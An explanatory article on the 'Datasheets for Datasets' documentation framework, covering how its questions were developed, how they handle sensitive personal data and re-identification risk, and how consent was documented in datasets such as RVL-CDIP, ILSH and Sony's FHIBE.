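# Datasheets for datasets: what they ask about sensitive data, collection, consent and permitted use

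## What a datasheet is and how its questions came about

A datasheet for a dataset is a document that answers a set list of questions about the data: why someone made the dataset, what is in it, how they gathered it, what others may do with it and who maintains it. In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or medical records, that engineers use to train or test a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format in a draft posted online on 23 March 2018, when five of its seven authors worked at Microsoft Research. The team revised the questions over roughly two years, and the final version (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the December 2021 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional computing society.

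In 2018, machine learning had no standard way of recording where a dataset came from, and the people who trained models on a dataset often had not helped make it. Researchers had already found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about as many as a third of darker-skinned women. Such errors can come from the data, and someone who only downloaded the data is unlikely to notice the problem.

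### The analogy with electronic components

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for every part they sell, even the cheapest resistor. Gebru and colleagues described one for a small aluminium capacitor, which lists the part's function, operating temperatures, tolerance, dimensions, pin connections, performance plots and compliance with the European directive on hazardous substances. Engineers need this information because a component's maker may never learn the purpose of the system it ends up in, and a deviation that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another. Gebru and colleagues argued that datasets are in the same position, and that the effects of a biased dataset, like those of a faulty resistor, spread through the whole system and are hard to trace back.

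The analogy with electronic components is imperfect because users can't check everything in a dataset's datasheet. A buyer with the right instruments can repeat many of the measurements in a capacitor's datasheet, and anyone with a dataset's files can count the images. But nobody can tell from an image file whether the woman in the picture knew that someone was collecting it, so the user has to rely on the creator's word.

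The draft also looked to the car industry and to medicine for precedents. Medicine is the better fit for the questions about consent, which owe more to its history than to electronics datasheets. American government researchers had experimented on people without their consent, in one case on syphilis patients who were never told they were ill. The United States now requires those who run drug trials to tell participants that the drug is experimental and to get their agreement.

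### Two audiences and seven groups of questions

"Datasheets for Datasets" addresses two main audiences. Datasheets are meant to make dataset creators, the people or organisations who assemble and release the data, think harder about what they are doing. They are also meant to tell dataset users (the paper calls them "consumers") enough to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. A creator may achieve the first aim but not the second by reflecting at length and publishing very little of it. Gebru and colleagues also hoped that policy makers, journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains might find the documents valuable. A lesser aim was reproducibility, since a researcher who cannot get hold of a dataset might build a similar one from its description.

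The final version has fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group also ends with an invitation to add other comments.

| Group | Questions | What they cover | Only for data about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Purpose, creator, funder | 0 |
| Composition | 15 | Contents of each record, errors, reliance on outside sources, confidential or offensive material, identifiable people, sensitive data | 3 |
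| Collection process | 11 | Method, sampling, workers and their pay, dates, ethics review, notice, consent | 5 |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Changes to the raw data, and whether a raw copy survives | 0 |
| Uses | 5 | Past uses, possible uses, uses to avoid | 0 |
| Distribution | 6 | Recipients, licence, restrictions from third parties or regulators | 0 |
| Maintenance | 7 | Contact, corrections, updates, limits on how long to keep the data | 1 |

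Nine of the questions apply only if the data relates to people, so a creator who decides it doesn't can skip all nine. "Datasheets for Datasets" therefore recommends a broad reading, under which any dataset of text written by people relates to people.

### The legal and ethical terms

The vocabulary of these questions comes from data protection law, copyright and research ethics. "Datasheets for Datasets" uses two datasets as test cases, and they make the terms easier to follow. The first, Labeled Faces in the Wild, contains 13,233 news photographs of faces, each with the name of the person shown. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released it in 2007 for work on face recognition. The second is a set of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University took from an internet newsgroup and sorted into favourable and unfavourable. Its later version has 2,000 reviews.

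Personal data is information relating to a person who can be identified, either directly or by combining it with other data. A face with a name attached is a clear example. The data subject is the person the data is about. In the face dataset, this is the person in the picture, not the photographer. In the film reviews, it is the person who wrote the review.

Consent, or informed consent, is a data subject's voluntary agreement after someone has explained what will happen to the data. Notice is the explanation alone, whether or not the person agrees. A licence is permission from whoever holds the copyright or other rights in the material, and it sets the conditions on which others may copy and use it. A newspaper can license a photograph even if the person in it has not consented.

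An institutional review board is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that examines proposed research on people and can refuse to approve it. The law mentioned most often is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has set conditions for handling personal data since May 2018. The 2018 draft described the regulation's aim as stopping the use of personal data without explicit consent. That overstates the role of consent, which is one of several legal grounds the regulation recognises.

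### Two years of revision

The authors wrote the first questions from their own experience, then tried to answer them for two datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews. They chose these largely because the original creators had documented them unusually well. Even so, they found gaps, repetition and unclear wording in the questions.

It also showed how much an outsider cannot find out. In the datasheet for the film reviews that accompanies the final version, six answers are "unknown", including who collected the data, when, and whether anyone reviewed the project's ethics. If exemplary documentation has these gaps, an outsider documenting an ordinary dataset should expect more. Only the dataset's creators can answer some of these questions, and only if they kept a record.

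Next, Gebru and colleagues gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies, in some cases helping the teams write datasheets and watching where the questions failed. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers commented on the draft, and a group of lawyers reviewed the questions. The paper does not mention consulting any data subjects. The resulting questions reflect what dataset creators were willing to answer and what users wanted to know.

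Working with the product teams led the authors to reword the questions to discourage a bare yes or no. Most of the final questions still have a yes-or-no form, but a request for a description or a link usually follows. This gives users explanations they can weigh, though free text is much harder to tally and compare than ticked boxes. The rewording works less well when the answer is "no", because the request for detail usually begins "If so" and the creator can stop there. When asked whether the film reviewers had consented, the authors themselves wrote "No" and pointed to their previous answer, which explained that the reviewers presumably knew their posts would be public.

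The product teams also prompted a change in layout. In 2018 the seventh group of questions was titled "Legal and Ethical Considerations". The authors found that teams were more likely to answer such questions one at a time, at the relevant stage of the work, so they moved the questions into other groups. A new group on uses brought the number back to seven. The authors gave no count of teams or answers, so this is an observation from practice, not a measured effect. It is plausible, because an engineer may leave a separate section with "legal" in its title for someone else.

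Putting the question about ethics review among the questions on collection also means that creators see it while a review is still possible. But readers who want to know how a dataset's creators treated the people in it must now gather the answers from several parts of the document. At least one question also disappeared. The 2018 version included a question about whether people had received any guarantee of privacy and how the creators would keep it, and the final list has no direct equivalent.

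The lawyers prompted the most consequential change. The 2018 draft included a direct question on whether the dataset complied with the GDPR. For the film reviews, Gebru and colleagues answered that the processed version might comply but the raw version did not, because it contained personally identifying information. This is legally doubtful, because the GDPR allows people to hold names and email addresses on certain terms, so the presence of a name doesn't determine whether a dataset complies. On the lawyers' advice, Gebru and colleagues replaced the questions about compliance with factual ones that bear on it. In the final datasheet for the film reviews, they simply reported that the raw files keep the name and email address under which each reviewer posted.

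An engineer can state a fact like that without legal training, and it stays true when the law changes or when the reader lives in another country. Asking for facts probably also makes companies less nervous, since the draft had warned that the details in a datasheet might expose an organisation to legal risk. But the people who know how the data was collected no longer have to say whether the collection was lawful. The user must work that out from the facts supplied, usually knowing less. This differs from the electronics datasheets that served as the model, in which a capacitor's maker declares compliance with the rules on hazardous substances. Gebru and colleagues ended up requesting no such declaration from the dataset's creator.

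### The intended workflow

Dataset creators are supposed to read the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data, then answer them once collection is complete. Similarly, they read the questions on preprocessing before starting that work and answer them afterwards. They answer the questions on distribution and maintenance before releasing anything. Reading the questions early could help data subjects most, because a team that sees the question about consent before collecting data can still ask for consent, rather than only report later that it didn't.

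Dataset creators skip questions that do not apply and leave open those they cannot answer, because Gebru and colleagues preferred an incomplete datasheet to none. In a stand-alone template available from Microsoft, Gebru and colleagues call the questions a starting point that creators should add to, revise and cut, and warn against treating them as a checklist. They also opposed automating the process, because its purpose was to make creators reflect. If a dataset changes occasionally, its creators should issue a new datasheet with each version, though Gebru and colleagues conceded that constantly changing data is harder to accommodate.

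All this assumes that creators plan a dataset and then collect it. The 2018 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" notes that creators rarely build datasets from the ground up and often scrape them from an existing source, with no way of obtaining consent afterwards. For such a dataset, reading the questions early can still change the decision to scrape, but not much else.

### Other templates

Datasheets were one of several proposals from the same years that often come up in discussions of dataset documentation. Another was data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets. According to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Empowering Ethical NLP* (2025), data statements address the use of data from specific populations to build technology for other populations. Their third version appeared in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024). Gebru and colleagues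 suggested including the data statement questions in the datasheet of any language dataset.

The Dataset Nutrition Label is modelled on food packaging. Berkman Klein Center's *The Dataset Nutrition Label Project* (2018) set out to create a standard label that people would recognise at a glance. Consumer Reports describes a later version with small badges that show whether a dataset has had an ethical review and whether it includes data from human subjects. The label's makers took some of their questions from datasheets.

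Data Cards date from 2022. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) describes them as documentation, with interactive visualisation, for datasets in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, has dataset cards, shorter pages that appear beside the data. Many users will see a dataset card long before they see a full datasheet.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), a Croissant file records general facts such as the dataset's name, licence and creators, the files it contains, the structure of its records, and details specific to machine learning, such as which part of the data is for training and which for testing. None of that concerns consent or sensitive data. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that an extension for responsible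 AI, known as RAI metadata, adds 20 attributes, which its designers drew from datasheets, Data Cards, data statements and a template for documenting crowd work.

Members of Bridge2AI, an American programme that prepares biomedical data for machine learning, first translated the datasheet's 2021 questions into a modelling language that computers can process. According to *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata* (2025), they have since moved to narrower versions for particular kinds of data, though the datasheet is still their main inspiration.

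## Questions about identifiable people and sensitive data

Before reaching these questions, a dataset's creator has to decide whether the data relates to people. This is easy to get wrong with scanned invoices or product reviews, which seem to be only about paperwork or products. Under the broad reading that Gebru and colleagues recommend, the reviews do relate to people. People often mention where they live or what illness they have when they write, and a creator who has decided that the data isn't about people has no reason to check for such details.

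### What a full answer contains

The question about confidential data needs an answer even when a dataset has nothing to do with people, because it comes before the questions that creators of such datasets can skip. Gebru and colleagues give the examples of data protected by legal privilege or doctor–patient confidentiality, and the content of private communications. Confidential data need not be sensitive. A company's internal emails about a late delivery are confidential, though they reveal nothing about anyone's private life, while a public profile that gives someone's religion is sensitive even though anyone can read it. The template requires only a description of the confidential material. A useful answer would also explain who expected the material to stay private and what allowed the creators to release it.

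Gebru and colleagues next ask whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender. If it does, they want a description of the groups, their distribution in the data and how the creators identified them. The method of identification matters because a person's own statement of their ethnicity is different evidence from a stranger's guess based on a photograph. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than 200 datasets that researchers use to study whether algorithms treat groups fairly. One of the most popular, German Credit, describes loan applicants. Many studies compare how algorithms treat the men and women in it, but the researchers apparently overlooked existing documentation showing that nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex from the data.

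The third question is whether anyone could identify individuals, either directly or "in combination with other data". Names, faces and account names identify people directly. Some datasets surveyed by Fabris and colleagues include full names, and others include social media handles. Indirect identification is harder to judge. A dataset from a speed-dating experiment at Columbia University includes each participant's age, field of study and the ZIP code where they grew up. Because the participants came from a small population, Fabris and colleagues think someone could plausibly work out who they were. A full answer therefore lists the fields that could be combined, how precise each one is, and what outside records someone would need.

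The last question is whether the dataset contains data that people might consider sensitive "in any way". The examples include ethnicity, health, finances, biometrics and criminal history, and a creator who answers "yes" must describe the data. For a large dataset, users need to know more than the categories. They also need to know roughly how many records contain sensitive data, how the creators searched for those records and whether they removed anything.

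### A worked example of indirect identification

Suppose a dataset covers a town of 20,000 people and gives each resident's sex and full date of birth, but no names. If ages run from 0 to 79, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations. Call this number *k* and the population *N*. A resident is unique if none of the other *N* − 1 people has the same combination, and the probability of that is:

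P(unique) = (1 − 1/k)^(N − 1) ≈ e^(−(N − 1)/k)

If a town has 20,000 residents and there are 58,400 equally likely combinations of sex and date of birth, the chance that a given resident shares theirs with no one else in town is (1 − 1/58,400)^19,999, or about 0.71. Roughly 14,200 of the residents would therefore be the only person in town with their sex and date of birth.

The formula assumes that every combination is equally likely and that residents' details are independent of each other. Neither is quite true. Real towns have more people of some ages than others, and moderate unevenness slightly lowers the overall share of unique residents while making people of less common ages more likely to be unique. Residents' details can also be related, as with twins of the same sex, who can't be unique while both live in town.

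To identify someone from a unique record, an outsider also needs a fairly complete second source that links names to dates of birth, such as an electoral roll. Neither source has to contain anything secret, so a creator can remove every name from a dataset and still have to answer "yes" to the question of whether people can be identified.

If the creators publish only the month and year of birth, the number of combinations falls to 1,920, and the formula predicts fewer than one unique resident in the whole town. The answer "contains dates of birth" therefore describes a much greater risk than "contains months of birth", though the two may look similar.

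### Three lists of sensitive data

The datasheet's examples are one of several lists a creator might consult. In European law, Article 9 of the GDPR defines special categories of personal data and forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Croissant, the machine-readable format, has a field called rai:personalSensitiveInformation. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete this field when they submit a new dataset and describes what belongs in it in its 2026 guidelines.

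| Kind of data | Datasheet | GDPR Article 9 | Croissant field, per NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political opinions, religious beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Union membership | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic data | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Biometric data | Yes | If used to identify someone | No |
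| Location | Yes | No | As "geography" |
| Finances | Yes | No | As "socio-economic status" |
| Government identity numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Criminal history | Yes | No (Article 10 covers it) | No |
| Age, gender | Under subpopulations | No | Yes |
| Language, culture, seniority | No | No | Yes |

The datasheet's list of sensitive data covers more kinds of potentially harmful information than Article 9 of the GDPR, though it omits philosophical beliefs and sex life, which Article 9 includes. Article 9 is a poor substitute for the list because a creator who took "sensitive" to mean only its special categories could fail to report that a dataset contains passport numbers or bank details, which identity thieves can use.

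The omissions from the Croissant field are stranger, since it lists seniority at work but not race. They go back to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), which lists seven "sensitive human attributes", from gender to seniority, followed by "Others (please specify)". NeurIPS kept the seven, added health and political or religious beliefs, and dropped the "Others" option. Most of these attributes describe what sort of people are in a dataset, so the field is closer to the datasheet's question about subpopulations than to its question about sensitive data. An author could write "English-speaking adults" and think the answer was complete, even if the files contained identity cards. However, NeurIPS offers its list as examples and refers authors to a longer guideline.

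Hugging Face's dataset cards have a heading, "Personal and Sensitive Information", with space for free text instead of a list that might be incomplete. Creators can mention anything, but those in a hurry get no prompts about what to include. Healthsheet, a 2022 adaptation of the datasheet for health data, has separate sections on demographic information and on de-identification, which means removing or disguising details that could identify a patient.

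### What an audit found in RVL-CDIP

Researchers use RVL-CDIP, a 2015 dataset of 400,000 scanned pages, to test programs that sort documents into types such as letters, invoices and résumés. The pages come from records that American tobacco companies had to hand over in litigation. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RVL-CDIP* has "More Information Needed" under "Personal and Sensitive Information". It has the same entry under social impact, biases and other limitations, but its sections on image size and category codes are complete.

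*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) reports that 15,956 of the dataset's pages, or 4.0%, contain sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, the government identity numbers that Americans use for tax and credit. These counts first appeared in 2024, in *De-Identification of Sensitive Personal Data in Datasets Derived from IIT-CDIP* (Larson, Cornehl Lima and colleagues). IIT-CDIP is the larger collection of tobacco documents from which RVL-CDIP was drawn.

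A team of nine people looked through the pages for sensitive data. They recorded eleven kinds of information and drew a box around each instance. They did not record business addresses or names, which appear on almost every letterhead. Two people inspected about half of RVL-CDIP, and the lead author inspected the rest alone. The team decided against hiring online workers, partly because of the cost and partly because many more strangers would have seen the material. On two smaller datasets, five annotators agreed closely on whether a page contained sensitive data (Fleiss's kappa was 0.918, where 1 is perfect agreement).

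The figure of 15,956 is probably too low. To make the work manageable for nine people, Larson and colleagues skipped duplicate pages and looked less closely at categories such as advertisements and news articles. That was sensible, but it means nobody has read all 400,000 pages carefully for personal data.

The team had hoped to use software instead. They tested four widely available detectors on 1,773 of the pages they had marked by hand. Seven of the eleven kinds of information were beyond all four detectors, including home addresses, places of birth and religion. Results for Social Security numbers varied:

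| Detector | Share of pages with a Social Security number that it found |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 97% |
| Google DLP | 93% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 77% |
| Microsoft Azure | 70% |

The detectors tended to miss numbers without a label close by, such as one in a table whose heading was far above it. Larson and Leach also cite a 2026 test in which large language models did worse on these numbers than a simple search for patterns. A creator could therefore run a reputable tool, find nothing and answer "no" in good faith. Naming the method in the datasheet is useful because a search with Azure and a reading of every page deserve different amounts of trust.

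The most common item in RVL-CDIP was date of birth, with 12,800 instances, followed by place of birth with 6,125 and marital or parental status with 4,228. None of these is among the datasheet's examples of sensitive data. Health and religion, which are on all three lists, had 60 and 43 instances. A dataset creator who worked only from a list of categories would have found the Social Security numbers but missed most of the rest. The question about indirect identification is more useful here, because a date of birth is dangerous mainly in combination with other information, and many of these pages are résumés with a name at the top.

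Larson and colleagues inspected four other datasets drawn from the same tobacco records and found Social Security numbers in all of them, even in FUNSD, which has only 199 pages. The makers of a derived dataset inherit whatever is on the source pages, and they are likely to inherit the documentation too. For example, the RVL-CDIP card's entries on where the data came from refer back to the parent collection.

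Larson and Leach replaced almost all the sensitive details, such as dates of birth, with invented ones in a matching typeface, and blanked out the rest. The work was laborious, but it didn't change the results when they ran a document classifier on 445 résumés before and after. Each résumé kept the same label. The test covered only one model and one type of document, but it leaves little reason to keep the real details in a dataset for sorting documents. The original version is still available for download.

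### Attributes that nobody recorded

A dataset can reveal information that it does not label. The original release of Labeled Faces in the Wild had no labels for race, but other researchers had added them by 2014, according to Fabris and colleagues. Anyone documenting the original release could have truthfully reported that it did not record race, even though a user could have labeled a few hundred of the photographs by race in an afternoon.

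The datasheet's wording covers data from which a sensitive trait can be inferred, because its examples include data that "reveals" race, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR uses the same verb, and the EU's Court of Justice has read it broadly. In 2022 the court ruled that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner fell under the article because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

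Taken to its limit, though, the broad reading makes the question useless. People can guess ethnicity from surnames, income from postcodes and illness from shopping lists, so the answer would be "yes" for nearly every dataset about people. Creators also can't foresee what a better model will be able to infer in five years. The sensible course is to report separately what the dataset records and what a viewer or a program could readily work out from it. The second part will always be incomplete, but users will at least know that they may still be able to infer sensitive information after its column has been deleted.

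Inferences can also be wrong. A program that guesses someone's religion from their name will mislabel some people, who may then suffer for a belief they don't hold. This is another reason to insist that creators answer the datasheet's question about how they identified each group.

### Measuring bias without exposing people

The points so far are reasons to collect less about people, but the original case for datasheets rested partly on the need to collect more. Researchers could show that commercial programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women only because they knew which group each face belonged to. Suppose a program is right for 95% of the people in a group that makes up four-fifths of the data, but for only 70% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and without group labels, no one can see the difference between the groups.

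Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic labels, which dataset creators may not have, for reasons that include the privacy of the people concerned. Fabris and colleagues found this conflict between privacy and checking for bias in datasets about academic publishing, whose creators typically replace researchers' names with numbers. This protects the researchers but makes it difficult or impossible to add their gender or ethnicity later and check whether an algorithm ranks them fairly.

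When a dataset records ethnicity, the people most likely to benefit from a check for bias are also the easiest to identify. Suppose the dataset for the town of 20,000 also records ethnicity, and 1,000 of the residents belong to a minority. An outsider who knows that someone belongs to the minority has to distinguish that person from only 999 others. By the same formula, about 98% of the minority are unique, compared with 72% of the majority.

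Restricting access is the best compromise that Fabris and colleagues describe. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, an American study, publishes some of its data openly but limits access to details such as ZIP codes that make people easier to identify. Demographic labels could be restricted in the same way. Another approach is to keep a web-scraped dataset private and publish the code that gathered it, but Fabris and colleagues admit that a determined person can still run the code. Either way, the datasheet can state which labels exist, how the creators obtained them and who may apply to use them. Outsiders would then know that a check for bias is possible, even if they can't run it themselves.

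### When a precise answer helps the wrong reader

A good description of sensitive data also helps people find it. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, wants datasheets to list known attacks on a dataset but acknowledges that publishing security details might help attackers. The same worry applies to personal data, and researchers who study it have withheld some details. Fabris and colleagues chose not to name the datasets that contain people's full names. Larson and Leach published totals but no locations, since anyone could match the locations to the original files and find each Social Security number. They also deleted their annotators' notes on which pages contained personal data.

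Publishing summary statistics can also help people find sensitive data. Larson and Leach report that 7.7% of the résumés in the test portion of RVL-CDIP contain a Social Security number, and the dataset's labels show which pages are résumés. Someone looking for these numbers could therefore search about 25,000 pages instead of 400,000. Larson and Leach judged that the benefit of removing the numbers outweighed the risk of describing the removal, though they hold that view "with less confidence than we would like".

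Their judgement seems right. A thief looking for identity numbers among business records would probably start with the résumés anyway, but an honest researcher who downloads the set to test a classifier may not know the numbers are there. The researcher might put the files on a shared server, or train a model that later reproduces parts of them. Such a researcher loses almost nothing if the locations are withheld, but without the totals would know no more about the numbers than someone who had seen only the blank entry on the dataset card.

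Creators who answer these questions before release have a much easier choice, because they can remove the sensitive data and then describe what they removed. Once copies of a dataset have spread, nobody can recall them, and every detail in the datasheet describes files that strangers already have.

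## Questions about collection, notice and consent

Questions about collection are harder to answer after a dataset is built than questions about sensitive data. A creator can find and delete a Social Security number without knowing how it got into the files, but the evidence about collection is in contracts, emails and signed forms, and is lost if nobody kept them.

### From acquisition to retention

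Gebru and colleagues first ask whether the creators observed the data directly, people reported it about themselves, or someone inferred it from other data. Creators who relied on reports or inferences should also explain how they checked the data. Without these answers, readers can mistake a guess for a reported fact, since an age a woman typed into a form looks the same in a spreadsheet as an age a program estimated from her photograph.

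Creators then state who collected the data, what the collectors were paid and when they did the work. Leaving out the pay may hide exploitation. It may also hide pressure to consent, because the paid workers in crowdsourced datasets are often the people in the pictures. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, warn that payment can be an inducement for people who take part out of economic need. The dates show whether the data is older than the project. If it is, nobody could have told people about the project when they produced the data.

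A datasheet's answer on ethics review should describe the process and its outcome, and link to any documents. A blank could mean that a board approved the project and nobody kept the letter, or that nobody ever asked a board. Even a full answer reveals little about consent. Andrews and colleagues point out that research rules class publicly available data as minimal risk, so boards never review many datasets of faces. Conversely, Posner, Sánchez-Mompó and colleagues report in *A dataset of human body tracking of walking actions* that their participants gave informed consent and signed a release for Toshiba Research Europe, but that the project neither needed nor obtained an ethics committee's approval.

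Creators must also say whether they got the data directly from the people it describes or from a third party, such as a website. Otherwise, a reader can't tell who made promises to those people. For example, a hospital that passes on scans may have told its patients that only their doctors would see the scans.

Gebru and colleagues ask for the most detailed evidence on notice and consent. For each, they want a description or screenshots of the process and the exact wording that people saw or agreed to. A bare "yes" would not show what people were told or what they accepted. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compared their own dataset with 27 others that researchers had used to check computer vision for bias. Only four of the 27 mentioned consent. Two of those did not explain how the creators obtained it. A third, Dollar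 Street, explained the process, but its stated purposes did not include developing AI.

Andrews and colleagues say informed consent requires that people have enough information, understand it, and agree without coercion. The exact wording people consented to lets a reader judge whether they had enough information and make a fair guess at whether they understood it. It is weak evidence that they agreed without coercion, which depends more on who was asking and what would have happened if someone had refused.

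If people consented, creators should describe how to withdraw consent and link to the mechanism. This is one of the few datasheet answers that an outsider can test, by following the link or writing to the address given. If the answer is missing, people may have no way to use their right to withdraw.

The last two questions concern what happens after collection. Creators report whether anyone has analysed the dataset's likely impact on data subjects, and provide the outcome and supporting documents. In the maintenance section, they state any limit on how long the data may be kept and how they will enforce it. If they skip the retention question, users may keep training models on records that the creators had promised to delete.

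### Consent in four templates

The 2018 draft had one question on whether people knew about the collection, and another on whether they were told what the dataset was for, whether they consented, and whether they could later withdraw. A creator could answer only the easiest part of the second question. The final version has separate questions on consent and withdrawal, each with a request for evidence. It also has new questions on ethics review, third-party sources and retention.

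The revision weakened the questions in two ways. Creators no longer have to state directly whether people knew the purpose of the dataset, so a reader has to find this in the wording of the notice, if the creator supplied it. The draft also had a question about whether the dataset could expose people to harm and what the creators had done about it. The nearest replacement in the collection group is a question about whether anyone carried out an impact analysis, and a creator who did none can truthfully answer "no" without mentioning an obvious danger. A later question on uses still covers harms.

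Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, publishes guidance on documenting machine learning called the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*. In the text on collection, it recommends recording how creators notified people and obtained consent, or why they didn't need consent. The datasheet has no question about why consent wasn't needed, and adding one would be useful. But the sample questions that follow Partnership on AI's recommendation leave out consent. Creators instead consider whether they would be comfortable if someone collected the same data from them. Consent appears only in a sample question on use, which also covers any limits the consent places on the data. A team that worked through the sample questions in order would reach consent only after it had finished collecting data.

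Hugging Face's dataset card has no heading for consent. Creators can mention consent under data collection or under personal and sensitive information, but the card doesn't prompt them to.

| | 2018 draft | Final datasheet | ABOUT ML sample questions | Hugging Face card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Separate question | Separate question | None | None |
| Consent | Combined with purpose and withdrawal | Separate question | Combined with limits on use | None |
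| Withdrawal | Combined with consent | Separate question | None | None |
| Retention | None | Separate question | Separate question | None |

### The Imperial light-stage heads

Researchers at Imperial College London asked 52 people to sit inside a light stage, a dome fitted with 82 lights and 24 cameras. *ILSH* (Zheng, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting 1,248 high-resolution photographs, which are for developing software that can show a person's head from angles no camera recorded. Such software helps make realistic avatars.

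The organisers sent each applicant an information sheet and a consent form before the visit. The sheet explained the purpose, the procedure, the legal basis, the rewards, who was funding the research and what to do if something went wrong. It also told participants that they could stop or ask the team to remove their data at any time. On the form, they confirmed that they had read the sheet and had the chance to ask questions, and that they were taking part voluntarily. They also agreed to let the team store the images and to let researchers use them to develop algorithms and train models.

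Imperial's ethics committee approved the collection. The team agreed to share the images only with research institutions and only for research. Anyone who wants them must sign a licence and disclose their identity, which gives the organisers a list of people to contact if a participant withdraws. But Zheng and colleagues don't say how they would remove a participant's images from copies that other researchers already hold.

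The consent form also covered "anonymization of personal data". To anonymise the dataset, the team renamed the image files with numbers, but anyone who knows a participant will still recognise them from 24 sharp photographs of their face. The exact wording would show whether participants learned this from the form and so made an informed choice. If the form promised anonymity without explanation, some of them may have agreed to something that the team could not deliver.

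Zheng and colleagues give no figure for the cost, but they show how a small group of volunteers can limit a dataset. Of their 52 volunteers, 37 were in their twenties and about two-thirds were men, which the team put down partly to recruiting at a university.

### Sony's FHIBE benchmark

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a much larger attempt. Sony AI built it to test whether computer vision programs work equally well for different groups of people. Xiang and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2025 that it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Commercial vendors recruited the participants, who mostly sent in photographs of themselves, including old ones. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) closely follows the questions of Gebru and colleagues and adds a few, such as what the collection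 cost.

Sony gave its vendors eleven points to include in their messages to potential participants, among them the project's purpose, the range of pay, Sony's plan to publish the photographs and demographic details, and the risk that strangers might use them for deepfakes or catfishing (luring people with a false identity). Everyone pictured then had to sign a consent form that covered biometric information and the transfer of data to countries with weaker protection. Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet is unusually thorough, but it only summarises the consent form, whereas Gebru and colleagues asked for the exact wording.

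Participants could answer "prefer not to say" about their pronouns, disability, pregnancy and detailed ancestry. They can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their pay. Sony commits to processing such requests within 30 days, after checking the person's identity. It then removes the photographs, replaces them with similar ones if possible, publishes the new version and emails all registered users to tell them to delete the old one. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether people can revoke consent for certain uses. Hutiri and Hoag describe no way to do this, for example by allowing research on a photograph but refusing its use by companies.

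Sony promises not to keep anyone's data for more than 20 years. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain how Sony will enforce the limit, beyond saying that it will replace data over time.

All this was expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for the 28,703 photographs it collected, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 per released photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. GeoDE, a dataset of photographs of objects, cost $1.08 per image. Sony's project took more than three years, and the team admits in *FHIBE*, an article about it, that they had assumed following best practice would be easier.

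Much of the money went on photographs that Sony could not use. It rejected 5,855 of them, about one in five, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because of signs that the person who submitted the photograph might not be the person in it. The team then searched by hand for online photographs of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found some for 14 of them. If the same rate holds for everyone else, more than 50 of the people in the published dataset might fail the same check. Some of them may have posted their own photographs, but others may never have heard of FHIBE, even though Sony holds a signed consent form for each of them.

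Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay was one reason fraudsters sent in strangers' photographs. The median participant earned twelve times the local minimum wage, and vendors offered more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people. Meeting participants in person, as the Imperial team did, largely avoids this problem but makes it hard to recruit in 81 countries.

### A photographer's licence and a subject's consent

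Many creators of image datasets have not asked the people pictured for consent and have relied instead on Creative Commons licences, standard copyright licences that anyone can attach to their own work. Andrews and colleagues call this the "Creative Commons loophole". In their view, some creators have mistaken the release of copyright for consent from the person pictured. The photographer usually holds the copyright but can't waive the rights that privacy and data protection laws give to the person pictured.

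They support this with three laws. In their reading, the Biometric Information Privacy Act in Illinois requires consent even for images that are already public, and China's Personal Information Protection Law requires individual consent for sensitive data such as biometrics. They also state that images containing faces are biometric data under the GDPR, but this is too broad. Under Recital 51, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that can identify a particular person, as face recognition does. Andrews and colleagues also acknowledge that consent is not always necessary.

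Their main point doesn't depend on the claim about biometrics, because a recognisable photograph is personal data even if no one runs face recognition on it. The current Creative Commons attribution licence does not grant privacy or publicity rights.

A selfie is a harder case, because the photographer and the subject are the same person. Someone who releases a selfie under an open licence has agreed to let strangers copy it, but has not been told what a face recognition company might do with it, so the agreement is not informed consent in the sense that a datasheet requires. The licence belongs under the datasheet's questions about distribution and does not answer its question about consent. Sony required its vendors to obtain the two permissions separately, with a signed consent form from each person pictured and a copyright agreement for each photograph.

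### Uses that nobody foresaw

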